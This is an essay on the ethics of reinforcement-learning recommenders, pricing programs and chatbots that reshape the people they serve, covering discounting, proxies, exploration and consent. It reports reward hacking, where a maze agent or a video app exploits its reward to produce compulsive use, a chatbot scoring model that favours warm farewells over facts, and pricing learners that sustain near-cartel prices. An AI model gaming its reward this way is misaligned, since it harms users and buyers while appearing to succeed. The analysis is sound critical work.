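# The ethics of reinforcement-learning systems that change the people they serve

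## Reinforcement learning and the ways it changes a population

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting. After each action, the program observes the result, receives a numerical score, and adjusts its later actions to raise its total score. The method drew wide attention through board and video games, which stay the same however often the program plays them. A recommender or a chatbot acts on people, and each action can slightly change their habits, tastes or opportunities. The program then learns from the people it has changed, and the ethical questions come from this loop more than from any single action.

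*The Societal Implications of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Whittlestone, Arulkumaran and Crosby, 2021) gave an early account of why reinforcement learning makes human oversight harder. Most AI systems of the time supported one identifiable decision by a doctor, a stockbroker or a lawyer, so a human could look at each output before using it. That isn't possible when a system makes hundreds of small decisions in a short time and keeps learning as it makes them. Whittlestone and her colleagues also expected the technique to change the nature of online influence, which is easiest to see by following one small system through a day of operation.

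### A video app that picks the next clip

*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022), a policy paper from the University of California, Berkeley, describes a hypothetical app that starts playing a clip as soon as the user opens it. The user can swipe to skip the clip or watch it to the end, and then the next one begins. Each time, the app decides only which clip to play next.

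That choice is the *action*. The *state* is the situation in which the app makes it. In the formal theory, the state contains everything that matters for predicting what happens next. In practice, the app has only its records of which clips this user finished or skipped, and when. The records don't include her mood or her reason for putting the phone down. The *reward* is the number the designer wants to make large, and the natural candidate here is seconds watched. The *policy* is the rule for choosing an action based on the state.

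A designer could write a policy by hand that shows the user a recent clip on the topic she most often watches to the end. Gilbert and colleagues point out that she would get bored of the topic, and the app would never discover others she would have liked. With reinforcement learning, the designer specifies only the reward, and the program learns the policy. It shows clips, records how many seconds the user watches, and shifts its policy towards the choices that earned more reward. To learn anything new, it sometimes has to show a clip whose result is uncertain, which is called *exploration*.

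What the program tries to make large is a sum over time. If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, the sum is

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^H r_H = \sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t r_t .$$

$H$ is the *horizon*, the number of future steps that count. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies each reward once for every step it lies in the future, so later rewards count less. Since nobody knows how a user will respond, the program maximises the expected, or average, value of this sum.

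An invented example shows how the discount factor $\gamma$ can change what the app plays. Suppose the app can open with a prank or with the first episode of a long series. The prank holds the viewer for 60 seconds and the two clips after it for 20 seconds each. The episode holds her for 40 seconds, but it gives her a taste for the series, and the next two clips hold her for 50 seconds each. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the prank scores 60 + 18 + 16.2 = 94.2 and the episode scores 40 + 45 + 40.5 = 125.5, so the app plays the episode. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the scores are 62.2 and 45.5, so it plays the prank. The two options score equally when $\gamma$ is about 0.46.

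The viewer watches for extra seconds after the episode because she has changed. A program that counts future reward credits a clip for changing her, whether she acquired an interest or a compulsion, because the reward records only the seconds she watches.

### Prediction, bandits and learning from old logs

Most machine learning in commercial use is *supervised learning*, which fits a model to labelled examples to predict the label of a new one. Such a model might predict how long a user will watch a clip, and it is judged by its accuracy. Reinforcement learning can instead train a policy to increase watch time by using it as the reward. If the user loses interest, a model that predicted this has succeeded, but a policy rewarded for watch time has failed.

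*Bandit* methods lie in between. They are named after the slot machine, or one-armed bandit, because they address the problem of a gambler who must find out which of several arms pays best while losing as little as possible on the others. A bandit version of the app uses what it knows of the user to pick a clip, then learns from the reward. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2023), which proposes regularly updated documents on what a system optimises and why, describes bandits as the case in which actions do not affect the environment. For the app, this means assuming that tonight's clip has no influence on the person who opens the app tomorrow.

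The advantage of that assumption is that a bandit algorithm cannot plan to manipulate anyone over many steps, because it does not calculate how an action affects later states. But the action can still affect the viewer, who may acquire the taste for the series. The bandit's designer will then see only a drift in the data that the model does not explain.

A program can learn *online*, updating its policy from its own operation, or *offline*, from a fixed log of what some earlier policy did. The recommender in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) learns offline, from sessions that another policy generated, and has no access to live users during training.

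Old logs reflect the choices of the old policy, which can badly mislead a program that learns from them. In *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, the main public account of reinforcement learning at YouTube, Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018) simulate ten items worth 1 to 10 points and a log in which the worst items appear most often. A program that learns from this log without correction ends up choosing each item in proportion to its value times its frequency in the log, so the best item gets less than 5% of the choices and the middling ones get the most. The correction weights each logged choice by $\pi(a \mid s)/\beta(a \mid s)$, the probability that the new policy $\pi$ would take action $a$ in state $s$, divided by the probability that the old policy $\beta$ took it. If the old policy showed a clip 1% of the time and the new one would show it 5% of the time,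 the record counts five times. With this correction, the simulated program finds the best item.

Offline learning spares users the trial and error, and Gilbert and colleagues expect companies to begin with it for that reason. This protects users only while the log stays fixed. YouTube's system learns from logs, but it trains continuously on people's new reactions, with a lag of less than 24 hours.

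### Three kinds of feedback

Gilbert and colleagues separate three loops that run through a deployed system, and the app contains all of them.

*Control feedback* is a fixed policy's reaction to what it observes. A simple example is a thermostat, which turns the furnace on and off using the same rule each time. A video app does the same when it shows a cooking clip to a viewer who has just skipped two football clips. People can still change even though the policy doesn't learn. If the rule responds to every sign of interest with more similar clips, the range of clips a viewer watches can narrow.

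In *behavioural feedback*, the policy itself changes in response to past results. If a room overshoots its target temperature, a smart thermostat changes how quickly it fires the furnace. Suppose the app records that people keep watching after clips that break off before the ending. The policy then shifts towards such clips for everyone, including users whose own behaviour gave no sign of this pattern.

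*Exogenous feedback* comes from outside the system. Video makers notice which clips spread and make more of them, and Gilbert and colleagues mention outrage and conspiracy as strategies that a recommender can make worthwhile. The app then chooses from a different stock of clips than the one it learned on. The app's sum of discounted rewards contains no term for the makers, so the app can't plan or avoid this effect.

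Engineers use the term *induced shift* for a change that a system's own actions cause in a population or in the data drawn from it. All three loops can produce one, but at different speeds. Control feedback works within a session, behavioural feedback works as fast as the policy is updated, and exogenous feedback works over the months it takes makers to change how they work. Freezing the policy in an emergency therefore stops only the behavioural loop.

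### Why retrained predictors raise the same questions

This also concerns companies that do not use reinforcement learning by name. In 2022, according to Gilbert and colleagues, Twitter, YouTube, Facebook and Snapchat still matched content to users mainly by supervised learning. But such a company retrains its model repeatedly. It deploys the model, the model's rankings affect what people watch, and the company trains the next model on logs of what they watched. Interconnects' *How all machine learning becomes reinforcement learning* (2021) illustrates this cycle with a subscription service that tunes its emails to keep the customers most likely to leave. The new emails, full of emojis, may win those customers over but annoy the loyal ones, and the next model then has to learn from a customer base that the last one unsettled. Waiting longer between updates makes the problem worse in one respect,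 because the current model has more time to shape the next one's training data.

Unlike a full reinforcement learner, the retrained predictor does not add up rewards over later steps. It still has behavioural feedback and can change the outcomes it predicts, an effect researchers call performative prediction.

A field experiment on a large short-video platform shows the cycle. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) report in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* that the platform tried to encourage people to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it raised the ranking scores of short videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to bed, for a randomly chosen group of users. During the campaign week, late-night use in that group rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%. Some of the increase persisted for weeks after the platform withdrew the boost.

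Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had underrated some users' appetite for celebrity content and showed them too little of it to correct the mistake. The campaign forced exploration that the system would not have done alone, users responded, and later updates gave them more celebrity content. The random assignment makes the rise in use hard to dispute. The explanation is less certain, because nobody randomised the retraining and part of the lasting effect could come from users forming new habits. Luo and colleagues did find that feeds shifted towards related content after the campaign, as their explanation predicts. The distinction matters less for the ethics of the case than for the engineering, because under either explanation a week of bedtime advice left people on their phones for longer.

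### Where such learning is in use

It is hard to tell from outside whether a system that adapts to its users uses reinforcement learning, so claims about deployment need some care. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, reviews field applications outside games, robotics and language models, and finds them rare and mostly poorly documented. *RecoMind* (2025) gives one reason they are rare: moving an industrial recommender from supervised to reinforcement learning is costly and risky. The paper proposes a way to make the move easier.

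There are nevertheless several confirmed cases in recommendation and messaging. Besides YouTube, Rawat documents a Facebook system that decides whether to send or drop a notification, and a system that ranks new items on the Chinese shopping site Taobao. Another case is the video company Kuaishou. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports a test on 20% of the users of its short-video feed in late 2024, in which average watch time rose 0.131% and weekly retention rose 0.021%. The same method had earlier raised total revenue on a live-streaming feed by 38.64%, so a small effect on watching does not mean the effect on spending will be small.

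Developers use reinforcement learning on chatbots mainly before release. In the method behind InstructGPT and the first ChatGPT, people compare answers, a second model learns to score answers as those people would, and reinforcement learning adjusts the chatbot to score well. Rawat classes this as a one-step bandit, because each episode ends once the chatbot has answered a prompt and received a score. The training doesn't account for how the answer affects the user afterwards. When the scores come from the chatbot's own users, the people it affects also shape its training. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained a scoring model on a million conversations with Meta AI, a tenth of which contained a "love" reaction. The answers it scored highly were often warm farewells. It was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and the researchers thought it useful only for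 tone and style.

The evidence is thinner for health messaging and road traffic. Rawat reviews no field cases of either, but his survey is a selection made for economists, so such systems may still exist. Whittlestone and colleagues listed clinical decision support as a possible future use, and Gilbert and colleagues treated fleets of automated vehicles as a near-future one. The closest confirmed system is the dispatcher at the ride-hailing company DiDi, which moves many cars but does not control traffic. It matches drivers to passengers every two seconds, using learned estimates of what a driver will go on to earn from each location.

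Google's data-centre cooling shows how an assumption can come to be treated as fact. Whittlestone and colleagues list it as an application of deep reinforcement learning, meaning reinforcement learning with neural networks. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* describes using trained models' predictions to adjust the settings, which could equally be supervised learning with a control rule on top. Rawat declines to count it as reinforcement learning until a public primary source establishes which method it uses. That is the right standard, and it should also apply to claims that feeds use reinforcement learning.

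### The size of the effects at YouTube

YouTube's system is the best documented of those that act directly on an audience. The learned policy does not compose the page. It is one of many programs that nominate candidate videos, and a separate model ranks the nominees. Its reward reflects clicks and watching, added up over 4 to 10 hours. Chen and colleagues tested a series of changes on live traffic:

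| Change tested | Time spent watching | Number of videos viewed |
|---|---|---|
| Training on data from exploration | +0.07% | not reported |
| Correcting for the old policy's choices | no significant change | +0.53% |
| Adapting the correction to pages with several videos | +0.85% | −0.16% |

Each row compares a new version with the version before it, so the figures do not add up to a total effect of reinforcement learning. They also provide little evidence about whether the program gained anything by changing its viewers, because both versions in each test used the same reward and no test varied the horizon or the discount factor. Rawat similarly argues that the measured gains come from better use of the logs and better-composed sets of videos, and that the value of planning ahead has not been measured separately.

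*Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) reports a second YouTube experiment that comes closer to that question. The experimental system kept the production system's network and input data but estimated engagement over the following days instead of immediate engagement. A small share of users received its recommendations for three weeks. Their engagement rose significantly above that of the control group, though the paper plots the gain as a curve and gives no figure in the text. The engagement data cannot show whether planning ahead worked because the system found videos that people were glad to come back to, or because it changed them into people who come back more.

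The matter also deserves attention even though the percentages are small. YouTube had roughly a billion users at the time, and an average change of less than one percent could mean no change in most of them and a large change in a few.

### What the loop leaves open

Suppose the clip app works as designed, and after a year its users watch more, like different things and follow different makers. We cannot use the reward to judge whether that change is acceptable, because a second of delight and a second of compulsion count the same. Gilbert and colleagues remark that people presumably do not use Twitter to maximise their time on the site. But the site may have altered what they do want from it.

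It is just as hard to say who is responsible for the change. Gilbert and colleagues describe someone who starts watching violent extremist videos on YouTube. The system learns to recommend more of them until the feed contains little else. The viewer chose to watch, the engineers chose a reward that did not refer to extremism, other people made the videos, and the system learned its recommendation policy from data.

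A company should first check the system's specification, meaning the choice of reward, horizon and data. Gilbert and colleagues locate the distinctive risks of reinforcement learning there, and a designer can examine these choices before the system is released. How people will respond is harder to know in advance. Chen and colleagues ran their tests for several days and judged them mainly by time spent watching. Luo and colleagues followed users for two months and found weeks of extra use after the campaign ended, which a test that stopped with the campaign would have missed.

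## Value judgements in the reward, the time horizon and the data

Engineers who build reinforcement learners usually start from somebody else's goal. In the tradition Rawat describes, they typically take the objective as given and ask how to compute a policy for it. But somebody has to turn "a good video app" into a number, decide how far ahead to count it, and choose what the program can observe. Each of these choices gives some people's interests more weight than others', whether or not anyone discusses it.

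Gilbert and colleagues sort the settings into four design choices and name a risk for each: "inappropriate flow" for the time horizon, "reward hacking" for the reward, "regulatory capture" for the trimming of information, and "Goodhart's law" for the training of several programs together. The labels come from several fields, and some fit loosely, so the problems behind them need explaining.

### How far ahead the system counts

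Gilbert and colleagues illustrate the time horizon with a driverless car. If the car plans only a moment ahead, it may learn to brake hard just before each stop sign, which wears out the brakes and alarms the drivers behind. If it plans many miles ahead, it may crawl along to save fuel and enrage other road users. No horizon is right for every activity, and changing it shifts burdens between the passenger and other people.

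"Inappropriate flow" here means that information passes between roles or parts of life that people had kept separate. A system that plans further ahead has to connect more events. For instance, researchers have tried to lengthen a recommender's horizon so that it accounts for what keeps video makers, as well as viewers, on the platform. Such a recommender may show a viewer a clip partly to stop the clip's maker from leaving. The viewer has no way of knowing this, and nobody asked her whether her attention could be used for that purpose.

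Designers often fade the future out gradually with a discount factor. With a factor of 0.99 a day, a harm that appears after one year counts at $0.99^{365}$, or about 2.6% of its size. A harm that appears after five years counts at $0.99^{1825}$, about one part in 100 million. Small changes to the factor make an enormous difference:

| Daily discount factor | Weight after 30 days | After one year | After five years |
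|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 74% | 2.6% | 0.000001% |
| 0.999 | 97% | 69% | 16% |
| 0.9999 | 99.7% | 96% | 83% |

For comparison, someone who discounts money at 3% a year still counts a cost five years away at 86% of its full amount. The effect of a discount factor also depends on the length of a step. If the app discounts per clip and a viewer watches 100 clips a day, a factor of 0.99 shrinks a reward one week away to less than a thousandth of its value.

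Discounting can reverse a decision. Suppose a tactic adds 10 minutes a day to a viewer's watching for one year. She then quits the app, which loses it the 30 minutes a day she would otherwise have watched over the next four years. Without discounting, the tactic gains 3,650 minutes and loses 43,800. With a daily discount factor of 0.99, it gains about 975 and loses about 77, so a program that maximises the discounted sum adopts it. The gain and loss are equal at a factor of about 0.996, and few people outside the engineering team would guess that such a small change in the factor could reverse the decision.

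Engineers have sound technical reasons to discount. The sum of an endless stream of rewards is finite only if later rewards shrink, and it is hard to train a program to recognize which of its actions caused a result months later. A designer also can't protect people simply by raising the discount factor, because a longer time horizon increases the reward available from changing them. And the discount factor applies only to what the reward measures. If the viewer had lost sleep over the app but kept watching, the lost sleep would not have counted at any discount factor.

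### What the reward measures

Watch time is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for something a designer cares about but can't measure directly. It rises whether people watch out of delight or compulsion. Gilbert and colleagues argue that the recommenders of 2022 had trouble separating content people valued from content that only engaged them, partly because the systems used a very short time horizon. A longer horizon would help only if people who regretted their viewing eventually watched less.

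A policy is *reward hacking* when it earns a high reward in a way its designer didn't intend. Gilbert and colleagues give the example of a program that is meant to find its way through a maze and is rewarded for getting closer to the exit. It can learn to go around the outside, which isn't a mistake by the program because the reward didn't require it to go through the maze. Gilbert and colleagues expect the equivalent on a video app to be compulsive use in place of entertainment and company.

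Goodhart's law, in its common form, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Suppose, for example, that the number of seconds a clip holds a viewer is the sum of two independent parts, an interest she would endorse on reflection and a pull she would regret, and that both follow bell curves. If the two parts vary equally from clip to clip, then on average half of a top-ranked clip's lead over an ordinary clip comes from interest. If the pull has three times the standard deviation of the interest, only a tenth of the lead does, since the share is $1/(1+3^2)$. Once the system promotes clips for holding viewers longer, video makers have a reason to find stronger kinds of pull, so using the measure as a target makes it worse, even if it worked tolerably well when the designer chose it.

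The obvious remedy is a better proxy, such as asking viewers the next day whether they were glad they watched. That would catch some regret, but it would also give more weight to people who answer surveys. Meta's experiment with "love" reactions to a chatbot suggests that approving reactions have their own bias. Engineers can also remove one component of a reward at a time, retrain the program, and see which component it was exploiting. Gilbert and colleagues recommend this kind of test but point out that it may leave several workable definitions of the reward, each implying a different purpose for the system. Engineers can't choose among those definitions by running more tests.

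### Who is missing from the data

A designer also decides what information the program receives. Gilbert and colleagues call this pruning information, and give the example of a traffic system that observes the road but leaves out pedestrians because including them takes a lot of resources. A car could track the eye movements of people at the kerb to predict who is about to cross, but training it just to keep a standard distance from other road users is far easier.

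Adding sensors can help when people are missing from a system's state, but not when they are missing from its reward. A car with no pedestrians in its state can't distinguish an empty kerb from one where a child is waiting, so it has to behave the same way at both. Even a heavy penalty for collisions can teach it only one level of caution for all kerbs, which will be too much at most of them and too little at a few. A car that observes pedestrians but earns no reward for sparing them a wait can distinguish the two kerbs, but it may still never give way unless a collision is likely.

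A video app's data leaves out people who don't use it. If a clip spreads a rumour about a shopkeeper who has no account, the app doesn't record his lost trade, and every measure it keeps can improve while he goes out of business. Interconnects' *Constructing Axes for Reinforcement Learning Policy* similarly argues that engineers see the consumer as the environment and money as the reward, even though a news feed affects more people than its users. The essay suggests that reinforcement learning may be acceptable in a smart fridge but not in the system that distributes a country's food.

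"Regulatory capture" usually means that an agency has come to serve the companies it oversees. Gilbert and colleagues use the term for a slower process, in which one company's vehicles come to dominate the roads, the signals its sensors can read become the ones that matter, and public agencies may rebuild streets to suit them. Their nearest real example, which comes from supervised learning, is Tesla's decision to run its Autopilot driving software on cameras alone. Tesla said its cameras were at least as good as human eyesight. Gilbert and colleagues object that the company published no account of how the change affected following distance, safety or cost, so outsiders couldn't judge it. This falls well short of capture, but it shows a company making a decision that affects other road users without telling them.

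### Pricing programs that learn from each other

The fourth choice is to let several programs learn in the same environment. Gilbert and colleagues connect this choice with Goodhart's law because control over a metric can backfire once others respond to it, and programs can respond to each other before a regulator notices. They cite the "flash crash" of 2010, in which trading algorithms reacted to one another and briefly erased about a trillion dollars in market value.

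Economists have studied this situation most closely in pricing. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market in which two firms sell similar products and let learning programs set their prices. In each period, both programs simultaneously choose from 15 prices, which run from slightly below the competitive level to slightly above what a monopolist would charge. Each program observes only the two prices from the previous period, so there are 225 possible states. Its reward is its own firm's profit. The programs can't communicate, and nobody instructs them to cooperate.

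They use *Q-learning*, which keeps a table with an entry for every price in every state, 3,375 in all. Each entry estimates the discounted profit that will follow from charging that price. After each period, the program updates the entry it has just used:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here $r$ is the profit just earned, $s'$ is the new state, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. In the main experiment $\alpha$ was 0.15 and $\gamma$ was 0.95. The new entry was therefore 85% old estimate and 15% new evidence, which was the latest profit plus 0.95 times the highest entry for the new state. The programs began by choosing prices at random and did so less and less often.

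Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions. Nearly all of them ended once neither program had changed its strategy for 100,000 periods. On average, the pairs earned 85% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would earn over ordinary competition. The figure was 64% with three firms and 56% with four. The simulation represented customers only as a demand curve, so neither program's reward included customers' losses.

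When Calvano and colleagues lowered the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.35, the share of cartel profit fell from over 80% to 16%, although it rose slightly at still lower values. A high discount factor made customers pay more in this market, whereas in the video example a low one left a harm out of the program's calculations. A designer therefore can't treat either a short or a long view as the safe default.

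To find out why neither program undercut the other, Calvano and colleagues forced one of them to cut its price for a single period. The rival cut its price in response, and both usually returned to the old level within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut lost money overall. The researchers concluded that the programs had learned to punish undercutting. Economists use such punishment to distinguish collusion from a failure to find the best price.

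Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, dispute that conclusion. They trained 1,024 pairs in the same market and found the same high prices and the same response to a price cut. Then they froze the learned strategies and tried other disturbances. In 960 pairs, when they forced one program to raise its price, the rival lowered its own price just as it had after a cut. In 914 pairs, play returned to the same price or cycle of prices from all 225 states. They also calculated the best possible plan against each frozen rival, and it earned 17.5% more on average than the program's existing strategy. In five pairs trained to the original stopping rule, the gain was 10.4%.

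Calvano and colleagues had considered a mechanical explanation but rejected it because both programs went lower still after a small price cut, as one would expect from a punishment. The matching drop after a price *rise* weakens that argument, though a strict rule could in principle punish any departure from the usual price. The profitable plans are stronger evidence against punishment. Calvano and colleagues had found that the programs lost only about 0.2% by not playing a perfect reply, but Lopes de Moraes and De Losso read that figure as covering a change of one step, whereas their own covers a whole plan. If so, the high prices survived because the programs stopped exploring before they found anything better.

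Buyers pay the same under either explanation, but a regulator would respond differently to each. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped the programs from learning and matched them with new partners, an index of the price rise, which runs from 0 for competition to 1 for monopoly, fell from 0.669 to 0.134. Splitting up the pairs therefore breaks the coordination without anyone needing to detect a threat. The effect may not last, though. Calvano and colleagues also swapped partners but let the programs keep learning, and profits regained much of what they had lost in less than a tenth of the original training time.

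High prices can arise without learned threats, or even reinforcement learning. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that much simpler systems can also reach them by estimating demand with a faulty model and then choosing the best price for that estimate. Prices also depend on the feedback a program learns from. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes simulations in which programs with full feedback, meaning that they also learned what the prices they hadn't charged would have earned, reached competitive prices. Programs with only partial feedback ended up charging more. An engineer might choose between the two based on how much computing they need and never learn that customers paid more as a result.

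### Evidence from real markets

The simulations are a poor guide to timing. The programs typically needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle, which would take years even if each period lasted a few minutes. Real shops also have changing costs, new competitors and managers who intervene.

The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) couldn't observe which stations bought it, so they looked for sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes or faster reactions to rivals. Clark and Ershov (2023) summarise the results in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. Assad and colleagues counted a station as an adopter if it changed on at least two of four such markers within four weeks, and about a fifth of stations did. Adopters may differ from their neighbours in other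 ways, so the researchers used adoption across the rest of a station's brand to isolate the software's effect, and estimated that it raised margins by roughly 15%. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted, and then by almost 40% compared with markets where none did. Because a margin is only the part of the price above cost, pump prices rose by a much smaller percentage.

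Better demand forecasting alone can hardly explain the pattern across markets, because it should also have helped stations with no local rival, and Assad and colleagues found no increase there. But nobody outside the companies knows how the software worked, whether neighbouring stations used the same product, or whether it used reinforcement learning. Clark and Ershov also report that in markets where every station had adopted the software, stations became quicker to match a rival's price cut but no more likely to follow a price rise, whereas the simulated programs reacted to both in the same way. The petrol data therefore support the worry about prices but do not confirm that the simulations have the right mechanism.

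Results from Amazon are mixed. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), a study of language models as sellers, cites earlier work that found repricing patterns there consistent with tacit collusion. PYMNTS's *AI Pricing Isn’t the Enemy Consumers Think It Is* reports on a study by Ron Berman and Hangcheng Zhao, whose data from nearly 2,400 product searches suggest that algorithmic pricing lowers prices in many competitive markets. People can also disrupt the coordination. In the laboratory experiment of *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm* (2025), participants could let an algorithm set their prices, but many overrode it or undercut it, and the early rise in prices faded. But in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026), participants charged more when the platform offered ready-made algorithms or nudged them to avoid price wars. Prices rose most when the platform recommended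 a particular cooperative strategy that participants could adopt with one click. Learning systems can raise prices, but it is still unclear how often they do so outside petrol retail.

American authorities have started to regulate the inputs. Secretariat's *Algorithmic Pricing, Antitrust Risk, and the Role of Economic Analysis* sets out the terms of a Department of Justice settlement on software that recommends rents. The software may not use other landlords' current confidential data in live recommendations, and any private data used in training must be at least twelve months old. The settlement also requires removing built-in obstacles to lowering a rent. In effect, the department now makes part of the decision about what the state includes, which the software's designers used to make, and does so on behalf of tenants who had no say in it.

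### Don't all institutions do this?

Human institutions also rely on proxies and discount the future. Schools teach to exam scores, hospitals manage to waiting-time targets, and companies put the next quarter ahead of the next decade. Without any proxies, an institution couldn't tell whether its work was succeeding, and without discounting, it would have trouble choosing between help now and the same help in fifty years. A proxy in a reward therefore doesn't by itself show that a designer has done wrong, and the fair comparison is with the proxy that human managers would otherwise have used.

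Automated optimisation still makes the gap between a proxy and its purpose more dangerous. A teacher told to raise exam scores also knows what a school is for, and there are things most teachers won't do to raise them. A learning program has neither that knowledge nor those limits unless a designer builds them into the reward or forbids certain actions outright. It also searches more widely. A television scheduler chooses one programme for everybody from a short list, while a recommender can choose from millions of clips for each viewer separately, and it will find the rare clip that is far more compelling than it is valuable. Human managers also have different blind spots, so some of their errors cancel out, whereas a mistake in a single discount factor affects every user at once.

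One advantage of automation is that designers must write their choices down. Clark and Ershov note that human colluders keep their pricing rules in their heads, whereas an algorithm's rules are in its code, and they suggest that authorities could test suspect algorithms in simulated markets before use. This is too optimistic about programs that learn. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso could read all 225 entries of every strategy they trained, but they found no intelligible pattern away from the usual prices. A regulator can read the reward, the discount factor and the list of inputs, but has to run the learned policy to find out what it does.

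## Learning by trying things out on people

A learning program has to try an action to find out what the action does. When pricing programs try out prices in a simulated market, no real customer pays those prices. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives another harmless example, a program that learned to beat champion players of the racing game Gran Turismo. It crashed only in simulation while it was learning, and its developers froze the policy before the races. No simulator reproduces people that faithfully, so a system that serves people does at least some of its learning on them. Gazi and colleagues point out that such trials can harm people, burden them or drive them away.

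Suppose an app chooses one clip a day for each of a million people, and 5% of the time it shows a clip other than the one it currently rates best, to learn from the person's reaction. Each day, 50,000 people then get a clip with a lower predicted reward. If the app picks those people anew at random each day, nearly four in five users will be picked at least once in a month, and about 125 will be picked on all three days of any given three-day period.

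This is an experiment in the ordinary sense, because chance decides who gets what and the purpose is to see what happens. Most such experiments are trivial, since a viewer who gets a dull clip can swipe it away. But the system uses the same exploration rule whatever the options are, and they might include sending a midnight notification to someone who sleeps badly.

Engineers call the constant 5% an *epsilon-greedy* rule. *Thompson sampling*, which most of the health programmes below use in some form, bases the amount of exploration on the evidence. If the data so far give a 70% chance that a reminder works better than silence, the program sends the reminder 70% of the time. As evidence accumulates, that figure usually moves towards 0% or 100%, so the program experiments less.

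### Commerce and medicine

University researchers would need permission to run randomised experiments on 50,000 people a day. Gilbert and colleagues observe that nobody holds technology companies to the same standards, although any reinforcement learner experiments on its users. *Taking the Person Seriously* (Greene, Shmueli and Ray, 2023) bases an ethical argument on this difference in standards.

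Greene and colleagues start from the A/B test, in which a company shows two versions of a page to random groups and compares the results. People choose the versions and interpret the results. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm does both, and it can find ways of treating users that nobody on the staff foresaw. They then compare this with how society treats other deliberate attempts to change behaviour. Certified therapists traditionally carried out clinical behaviour modification. Scientists who study it need the participants' consent and usually an ethics board's approval, but a platform can run an automated version without either.

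They also doubt that platforms could get meaningful consent if they tried. The program learns from scrolls and pauses that users hardly notice making, and people can't agree to develop a habit they are unaware of. The company also can't describe the experiment fully in advance, because the program chooses its exploratory actions partly at random. European data protection law requires companies to state why they collect data, but Greene and colleagues read it as often letting them rely on their "legitimate interests" instead of consent.

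Medical ethics distinguishes therapeutic interventions, which doctors expect to benefit the patient, from non-therapeutic ones, which may not help and may even cause slight harm. Greene and colleagues class random exploration as non-therapeutic and compare it to giving unlucky users sham surgery and sugar pills. Doctors who use such interventions are bound by licensing, professional codes and malpractice law. Their accepted goal is the patient's health, whereas a company can train its system on a reward that reflects only its own profit.

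The comparison with sugar pills fits only partly. A doctor who gives a sugar pill knows that it contains no active ingredient, whereas the app tries a clip because its value to the viewer is uncertain, and she may love it. She may also gain later, because the app has learned more about her taste. But that benefit depends on the reward, since an app rewarded for seconds watched may have learned what keeps her awake rather than what she likes.

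Health trials also give people options in order to learn, so the line between therapeutic and non-therapeutic actions can't by itself separate medicine from commerce. The argument is stronger on duties, because a patient in a trial has a research team that must protect her and a board that can stop the work, while a viewer has neither.

### Facebook's emotional-contagion study

The best-known dispute over experiments on a platform concerns a study of whether people can catch emotions from posts alone. For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the News Feed, its main page of friends' posts, for 689,003 people. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports the study, which involved no reinforcement learning.

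Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a standard list. For one group, the feed left out each positive post with a probability between 10% and 90%, which varied from user to user. For another, it left out negative posts in the same way. Each group had a control group whose feed dropped a similar share of posts at random. The researchers then counted the emotional words in what the users themselves wrote:

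| Posts that the feed reduced | Positive words in users' own posts | Negative words in users' own posts |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.1 percentage points | +0.04 percentage points |
| Negative | +0.06 percentage points | −0.07 percentage points |

The largest of these effects was 0.02 standard deviations. At the study's average rate of writing, a drop of 0.1 percentage points in the share of positive words means one fewer positive word in more than a month. The effect on how much people wrote was easier to see, with users writing 3.3% fewer words when the feed hid positive posts and 0.3% fewer when it hid negative ones. A reinforcement learner rewarded for activity could have acted on that difference without anyone asking about emotions.

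Random assignment makes it hard to dispute that the feed changed people's words. The claim that it changed their feelings is weaker, because people may match the tone of a conversation without sharing the mood. Kramer and his colleagues argued that small effects matter at scale, calculating that even the smallest would have corresponded to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013. That argument also strengthens the case for consent, since an effect that matters for public health is worth asking people about.

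Nobody had asked the users whether they wanted to take part. The paper treated their acceptance of Facebook's Data Use Policy, required to open an account, as informed consent. Cornell University, where two of the researchers worked, decided that the project fell outside its review programme because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. After publication, readers questioned both points. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, replied that a private company had no obligation to follow the federal rules on human research, and he defended the decision to publish. But he called it a matter of concern that Facebook might not have fully respected informed consent and the chance to opt out.

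The dispute therefore exposed a gap in the rules more than a breach of them. It also arose only because the researchers published their work. Companies routinely compare versions of their products on users, as OpenAI did with its chatbot model GPT-4o, and a program that explores continuously produces no paper that could prompt a similar dispute.

### Health programmes that learn under supervision

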